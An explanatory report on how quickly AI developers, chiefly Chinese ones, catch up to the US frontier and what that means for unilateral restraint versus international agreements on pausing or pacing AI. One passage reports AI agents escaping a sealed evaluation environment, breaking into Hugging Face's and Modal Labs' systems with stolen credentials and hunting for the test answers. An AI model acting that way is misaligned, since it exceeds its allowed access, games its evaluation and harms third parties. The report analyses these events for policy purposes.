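# Fast catch-up in AI and the case for international agreements over unilateral restraint

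## The argument and the terms it uses

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. People in the field call these models, and the companies that make them, the frontier. When one developer's model does something for the first time, a rival's model tends to do it some months later and at lower cost. For most purposes this catch-up is ordinary competition. But it is a problem for people who think frontier development is moving dangerously fast, because a company or country that slows down alone may simply be overtaken.

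Many of them conclude that restraint needs an agreement between states, above all between the United States and China. Their reasoning rests on six premises:

1. Followers trail the frontier by months.
2. Followers would keep going if the leader slowed down alone.
3. One-sided restraint therefore buys little time, or hands over the lead. (A leader six months ahead that stopped for six months would find its rivals level with it at the end, if they kept their pace.)
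4. An agreement between states could bind the followers as well as the leader.
5. The parties could check one another's compliance well enough.
6. Such an agreement is better than trying to stay far ahead.

Someone could accept the first three premises, which make a case against acting alone, and conclude that the leader should speed up rather than seek a treaty. The factual claims are also less secure than they look. Followers learn from the leader, so a leader that slows down may slow its followers too. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and argues that the United States could therefore regulate its own companies without necessarily needing a deal with Beijing. Know-how that spreads fast enough to keep followers close may also let a signatory cheat in secret, so evidence of fast catch-up strengthens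 the case that an agreement is necessary but makes it less likely that one would work.

### Terms

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It is measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for the power of the resulting model. This is why many proposals to limit AI would do so by limiting compute.

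Export controls are a government's rules on what its companies may sell abroad. In AI, the term mostly means US limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to the policy, traces it to the ideas that restricting hardware can control AI development and that the United States should exploit "choke point" technologies, which rivals cannot easily get elsewhere. In 2026 the controls also covered models. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

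Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is one of several ways to catch up. ChinaTalk prefers the wider term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Followers also use methods that the leader has already proven, cheaper training data, published ideas and, occasionally, stolen secrets.

An open-weight model is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run or modify the model, and the developer cannot take the copies back. By the summer of 2026, both distillation and the release of open-weight models were in dispute in the United States. Simon Willison recounts on his weblog that Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but denied that it had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models.

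A pause stops some defined activity for some period, such as all training runs above a certain amount of compute. Pacing means running frontier development below its maximum speed, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice. Leicht and Singer (2026) mention several candidates in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*: thresholds for what models can do, limits on how companies allocate compute, and rules on how they split resources between serving current models and building new ones. Holding back a finished model for extra testing before release is different, as ChinaTalk points out, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

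Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems increasingly take over the work of designing and training their successors. If each generation builds the next faster than people could, progress may accelerate, and a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does today.

Unilateral restraint can mean restraint by one company or by one country, and the difference affects whether a treaty is needed. When a company holds back alone, its domestic competitors benefit first. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller experiments continued during the delay, and Amodei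 argued that only a law could get every company to take part.

A law would deal with the domestic half of the problem, because a government can hold all the companies on its territory to the same rules, but it cannot do this to foreign companies. If the United States restrained its own industry, for example, it would end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic but leave the race with China unchanged.

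### The 2023 letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023, made the first prominent demand for a halt. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", so no lab was being asked to stop alone. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce.

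Critics replied that other developers would carry on. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China". Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*, also noted that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would not comply and preferred regulation. Schmidt thought people might be understating the technology's dangers and worried about a race to the bottom, but he wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails.

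The institute argued in its list of frequently asked questions that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by being first to build a powerful system that its makers may be unable to control. The timing argument holds only if the followers are more than six months behind and the pause ends on schedule. The institute conceded that the coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". No leading developer paused. The institute had suspected that the companies would privately welcome a pause but kept going because of competitive pressure, and company employees said the same about themselves three years later.

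### Why the question returned in 2026

Two developments brought it back. The first was that AI systems began to do a large share of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. It also described an experiment in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured progress in closing the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves by itself and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

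These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company attached caveats to them. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic held that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and might never arrive, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Then, in July, by OpenAI's own account, its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model it kept for internal research escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents found an unknown vulnerability that let them onto the open internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own work, Nolan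 reports. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a second victim, Modal Labs, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development". The episode is evidence that a leading developer could not contain its own agents, but it is not evidence for or against AI systems improving themselves, although people soon raised the two worries together.

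In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which josefely (2026) cites in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

### Anthropic's statement and "Pacing the Frontier"

Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expected to use that option itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause, it said, would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic considered even detecting a breach, a lower standard than verifying compliance, harder than with earlier weapons, since a training run is much easier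 to hide than a missile silo and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". A single lab could pause at once, but Anthropic thought this would do little more than "change who the front-runner is".

Critics doubted Anthropic's sincerity more than its reasoning. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, mocked the company for warning of the end of humanity and then racing ahead anyway. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing sceptic, called the statement rhetoric ahead of a stock market listing and said Anthropic did not plan to take the option it described. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports both reactions. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced the six-week delay eleven days later. The delay is some evidence against Marcus's reading, but it affects one training run at one company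 and is far smaller than the pause Anthropic had described.

"Pacing the Frontier", a short statement by employees of the leading AI companies, followed on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create the technical means and governance arrangements to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", which is close to the third premise above. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to pause.

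On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 867 of them by name, according to the copy of the list saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By mid-September, Leicht and Singer put the number at nearly 1,400. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. A tally in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* suggests that support was uneven across companies. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

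The cautious wording attracted people who disagree about a great deal. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao described a "deadly race" that people must slow together to survive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the authors had softened their language about the danger too much. thezvi, who endorsed the statement, thought the vagueness was necessary to attract so many prominent names.

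### The main camps

Some groups want states to negotiate limits now. At MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous lines of research, while today's applications stayed available. More than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. The campaign group PauseAI answers the objection about China by pointing to Beijing's AI rules, which it considers stricter than almost any other country's.

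A July 2026 report that Axios describes in *First look* (2026) recommends a milder version, a "verified slowdown" by the two powers, so that the step to superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a more technical version, a hardware-based pause of about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make chips that can only run existing ones.

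A second camp wants to first develop the means to slow frontier AI development, then decide whether to use them. It includes most of the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" and, by their own account, Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's September 2026 plan, which starts by placing independent evaluators inside the companies, also belongs here. So does a letter published that month on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together on pacing frontier development.

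Advocates of a wide lead draw the opposite lesson from the rivalry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work). On this view, the United States should guard its lead with chip controls, tighter security and faster development. The Future of Life Institute replied that such a race makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds.

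ChinaTalk holds that Washington could slow its own companies without losing its lead. This puts it in a smaller camp that sees a treaty as useful but possibly unnecessary.

Others reject any slowdown, and in late 2026 they included the US and Chinese governments. Trump showed no interest in pacing, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", though he would restrict systems able to rewrite their own goals. Another senior Chinese adviser, Gong Ke, opposed letting company chiefs set the pace of AI at the same forum, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, but wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which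 ones they must report. The two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to notify each other of incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) stresses that neither arrangement has any means of enforcement or verification.

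## How far followers trail the leading AI developers

The first of the six premises, that followers trail the frontier by months, is the easiest to measure. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly fall between three and eight months, and people on opposite sides of the debate cite similar figures. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which questions whether Chinese catch-up rules out an American slowdown, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones. David Sacks, who thought every month mattered in the race, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China".

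### Two kinds of gap

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two meanings of a gap in months. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because anyone can calculate them from past scores, whereas the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

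The two gaps differ when the leader speeds up. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one point a month on a capability index. In July the leader has 106 points and the follower has 100, the leader's score in January. The follower is six months behind and needs six more months to reach 106. Now suppose the leader has instead gained two points a month since January and has 112 in July. The follower's 100 points still match the leader's January score, so the backward-looking gap is still six months. But the follower needs a year to reach 112 at one point a month, or six months if it also doubles its speed.

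Someone deciding whether to stop needs to know the forward-looking gap. If a leader stopped at 112 points and the follower kept its pace with nobody ahead of it, the follower would take a year to catch up. The usual comparison would put the lead at six months.

scaling01 estimated both gaps for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Its score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which made the backward-looking gap 4.4 to 5.3 months. In April, however, Anthropic had launched a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models, scaling01 expected them to reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. A line through Moonshot's models alone gave December 2026, or 8.6 months. Counted from the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the wait would be roughly five to eight months. These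 are extrapolations from straight lines, and the score for Mythos Preview is scaling01's own conversion from a different index that Anthropic uses.

### General tests

The scores behind that calculation come from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiles the index from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and adjusts them until they predict the observed results as closely as possible. This method, which comes from the statistics of school examinations, allows Epoch AI to compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

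For each day, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since a US model first surpassed the best Chinese model available, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 this gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The newest models in the data are from December 2025, and by then no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI released that April.

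Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading US models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is therefore a rough guide to China's lag, although open-weight models also include American ones such as Meta's. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged three months up to October 2025, and later put it at four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

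These figures are not directly comparable with the seven months for China, so they don't show that the gap has halved. In the 2026 study, Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty by recalculating the index many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model can pass this test while probably being worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that scaling01 estimates for OpenAI's models.

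The US government estimated an even longer lag. In April 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), gave each field equal weight and fixed the list before seeing the results. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model appeared to match US models that were two months old.

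### Cybersecurity tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability. Open-weight releases can't be reversed, so this gap is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag for the leading open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models from 2025.

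AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, did as well as the best US models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. The range of four to seven months thus describes GLM-5.2, and V4 Pro was further behind on long attacks. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them and because a model may stall either for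 lack of hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after the models that GLM-5.2 matched but before GLM-5.2 itself. They produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, which resembles the example of a leader that speeds up. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, so defenders cannot tell from it whether they have only four to seven months or longer.

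Kimi K3 soon provided a partial test. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 separate tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, whereas the strongest US models did so in 20 tasks on average. The assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months.

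Epoch AI has since built a cyber version of its index. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write working attacks, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October 2026 that puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That lag is longer than most of AISI's figures for GLM-5.2, but the tests differ, so the comparison is not good evidence that the gap widened over the summer.

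### Why the estimates disagree

Several groups compared GLM-5.2 with older US models, and their results show how much the choice of test can matter. Z.ai, the model's developer, claimed that its coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular composite of about ten tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports separate results for cybersecurity and for all the fields it tested. Each lag below is the time between the release of the matching US model and the release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026.

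| Test | US model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| All fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

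Some of this spread reflects real differences between skills, since a developer can concentrate on coding and neglect mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model, even though scaling01 judged its coding comparable to that of the newest US models. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to any single figure for the gap because it hides which capabilities the followers have matched.

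Developers can also tune their models to public tests, and CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro hint at this. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%, but these tests were too easy to separate the two models. The gap was large on two tests whose questions are not public. V4 Pro scored 46% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, against 79% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. GLM-5.2 later scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, one of the two models that Z.ai had compared it with.

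Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may optimise harder for public benchmarks, so its own estimate of the lag is probably too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated from data it describes as imperfect that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that is right, a four-month lag on public tests would mean seven or eight months on private ones, close to what CAISI found for V4 Pro.

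Other errors can make the gap look larger than it is. To keep their questions secret, people who test Chinese models often rent them from outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its score. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, argues that CAISI's mix of benchmarks had a huge effect on the overall score, and puts the gap at three to seven months on Epoch AI's index since early 2025. It also criticises both organisations for testing coding with a bare command line and a fixed budget, although developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code.

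Gaps in percentage scores are a poor measure of how many months one developer trails another. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, October 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by 3% on LiveBench, another set of tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. A DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The lag in months depends on how quickly LiveBench scores rise, and gaps tend to shrink as models approach the maximum score.

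### Models that nobody outside the company can use

Nearly all these comparisons measure the time between release dates, but developers can use a model before they release it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, although scaling01 notes that it may not have been the same version. Some models may never be released, which Epoch AI lists as another reason its figures may understate the gap, since it can only score models with enough public results.

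scaling01 goes further and suggests that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about their hacking and weapons-related abilities, and that Kimi K3 would not have looked close to the frontier otherwise. That is a guess about models that outsiders had not seen. Followers hold models back as well. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). scaling01 thinks US companies test for longer and that this could add about a month to the true gap.

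This problem matters for restraint because a company that delays its releases will appear to be losing its lead, even if its internal models are as far ahead as before. Under recursive self-improvement, the internal models would matter most, because the company can use them for research without selling them.

Equal scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. scaling01 gives the example of two countries with equally good models, one with a million of the latest chips and the other with older, slower ones. The first could put far more AI workers on a problem and get answers sooner. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so China would have less capacity to use an equally good model.

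### How much time the lead would buy

Correcting for these problems would mostly lengthen the lead, but not to years. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by eight months already includes private tests, and adding the six weeks that Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic gives less than ten months. The lead may be growing again. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

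Judging by Epoch AI's index, the Future of Life Institute was right that China could not have caught up during the six-month pause proposed in its 2023 letter. The first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 appeared 14 months after GPT-4, about eight months after a pause starting in March 2023 would have ended. The same pause in the summer of 2026 would have used up most or all of the American lead if Chinese developers had kept their pace.

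A single company would have less time than its country before rivals caught up, because its domestic rivals are closer. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that OpenAI and Anthropic were on practically the same trajectory and that Google was already behind the best Chinese developers.

All these measurements come from years when US companies kept releasing better models and Chinese companies could learn from them. A steady lag of about six months could mean that Chinese developers were advancing independently at the same speed, or that they were relying heavily on the leaders and would slow down without them.

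## How followers catch up, and how much they depend on the leader

A lag of about half a year is surprisingly short, given that American developers have many times more compute than Chinese ones. Followers make up the difference partly with their own talent and inventions, and partly by drafting behind the leader. If the leader slowed down, followers would keep their talent and inventions but eventually lose the benefit of drafting. The second premise, that followers would keep going, therefore depends on how much of their speed comes from their own work.

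### What followers have of their own

Chinese developers have plenty of good researchers. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. But many of them work abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the companies with the most compute probably also have the best talent, partly because they pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

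Chinese developers also invent techniques of their own, many of which get more out of scarce chips. In testimony to the US House select committee on China, Kyle Chan described DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a version of the mechanism language models use to relate each word in a text to the others that needs less computation. Other Chinese developers, including Z.ai, have adopted it. Moonshot AI developed a different variant that can handle texts of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) with far less computing and memory.

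Epoch AI doubts that a shortage of compute makes followers better inventors than leaders. Most of a developer's compute goes on experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas, and some methods help more at larger scale. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, and later the reasoning models that work through a problem step by step before answering. Chinese inventions also help American companies, which can read the papers and download the models.

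Chinese developers depend on the US more for computing power than for research. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they get most of this computing power by renting chips in data centres abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 using American chips in Thailand and data it had illicitly obtained from US developers. An American slowdown would not by itself end Chinese access to American chips, which depends on export policy.

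A country short of chips can still produce one strong model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect an entire ecosystem more than any single training run. A developer can put its best chips into one run, but then it has fewer left for experiments and serving customers.

### The channels of drafting

Distillation is the catch-up channel with the best evidence. The term now also covers training on a stronger model's outputs, but it originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies do not show these probabilities to customers, so a rival can copy only the finished text. "Synthetic data" would be a better name for what the rival collects.

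In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects points out that the volumes varied widely. MiniMax's 13 million-plus exchanges and Moonshot's 3.4 million might total 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, while DeepSeek's 150,000 would have had a negligible effect. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million by Alibaba. Either the practice had grown or Anthropic had become better at detecting it. These counts rely on Anthropic's own judgement about which customers were distilling, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping them.

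This data is valuable because of how developers now train the best models. The early stages teach a model to imitate text from the internet. Later stages rely on reinforcement learning, a slow and expensive process in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Hindustan Times reports that American firms spend more than half their compute on such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower can skip some of that trial and error by training on the successful attempts. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

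Because a follower decides what to ask, it can also concentrate on particular skills (CNAS 2026). Chinese developers have concentrated on coding. American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning, but according to ChinaTalk this protects coding less well than mathematics. When a model works on a customer's software, the customer can see each file it edits and each test it runs. The follower can train on that record, check the code by running it and add reinforcement learning of its own. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where China has relied most on American models and is closest to the United States. It is also the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement, since AI research is largely software work.

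Other channels are harder to measure. Followers learn from published papers, from gossip, and by working out a leader's method from whatever the leader reveals. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

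Followers sometimes benefit just from learning that something can be done. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's breakthrough shows others that the effort is worthwhile. A source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. At the time, DeepSeek was also considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

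Waiting also makes training materials cheaper. Frontier developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training models. Vendors often sell the same products more widely months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two otherwise identical developers waits and pays a tenth of the price. It gets the same training result and can spend the savings elsewhere.

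Followers can hire people who know the leader's methods, but leaders also hire from followers and usually offer more money. Stealing the leader's weights would help a follower most, because it would have the finished model without training anything. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting weights so that China cannot quickly erase the American lead. The accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in early 2026 were about copied outputs rather than stolen weights.

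Followers still have to train their own models, whichever of these channels they use. Epoch AI estimates that even a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

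### Why repeating a result gets cheaper

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, partly because methods improve and partly because of drafting. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and estimates of its speed range widely. The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for pretraining fell by about a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar estimates, Dario Amodei's guess of about four times a year and an estimate of about three times a year from a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues.

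MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reached a much higher estimate by measuring how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls. MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each of several score levels, it identified the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. It then fitted a straight line to those models' compute on a logarithmic scale to get an annual rate of decline. The median across the levels was 16-fold per year, and an average using weights that MIRI chose by judgement was nearly 60-fold. The compute needed to match a given model halves about every three months at the lower rate and every two months at the higher.

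As a check, MIRI compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests. This fits the faster rate, although MIRI chose both models because they were unusually efficient for their time.

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 exists because the two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining. MIRI also deliberately counted gains from later training stages and from distillation, because followers learn from existing models. Its figure describes the cost of repeating a result and doesn't show that efficiency at the frontier improves 60-fold each year.

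Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to the post. One suspected that two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, had set the early points on the lines too high, making almost any later model look like a great improvement. MIRI reran the calculation without them. The average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. A more lasting objection was that the results vary between score levels, from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, and depend on choices that should not matter much. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in a 2025 paper, found a range from 2 to 400 with a median of about 10, and put the result in an appendix because they considered it unreliable.

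Another objection is that developers of newer models have had more time to tune them to popular tests, and that test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also shift some of their computing from training to answering questions, so counting only training compute understates how much they use. MIRI acknowledged that its method is sensitive to error, because it picks the most efficient model at each level and so favours models whose compute has been underestimated.

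The two sides' forecasts differ less than their argument suggests. After allowing for these problems, MIRI forecast a 20-fold reduction in training compute over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, it predicted that someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a year later with a twentieth of that compute. The critical commenter predicted a thirteenth, though he or she thought the index would overrate later models.

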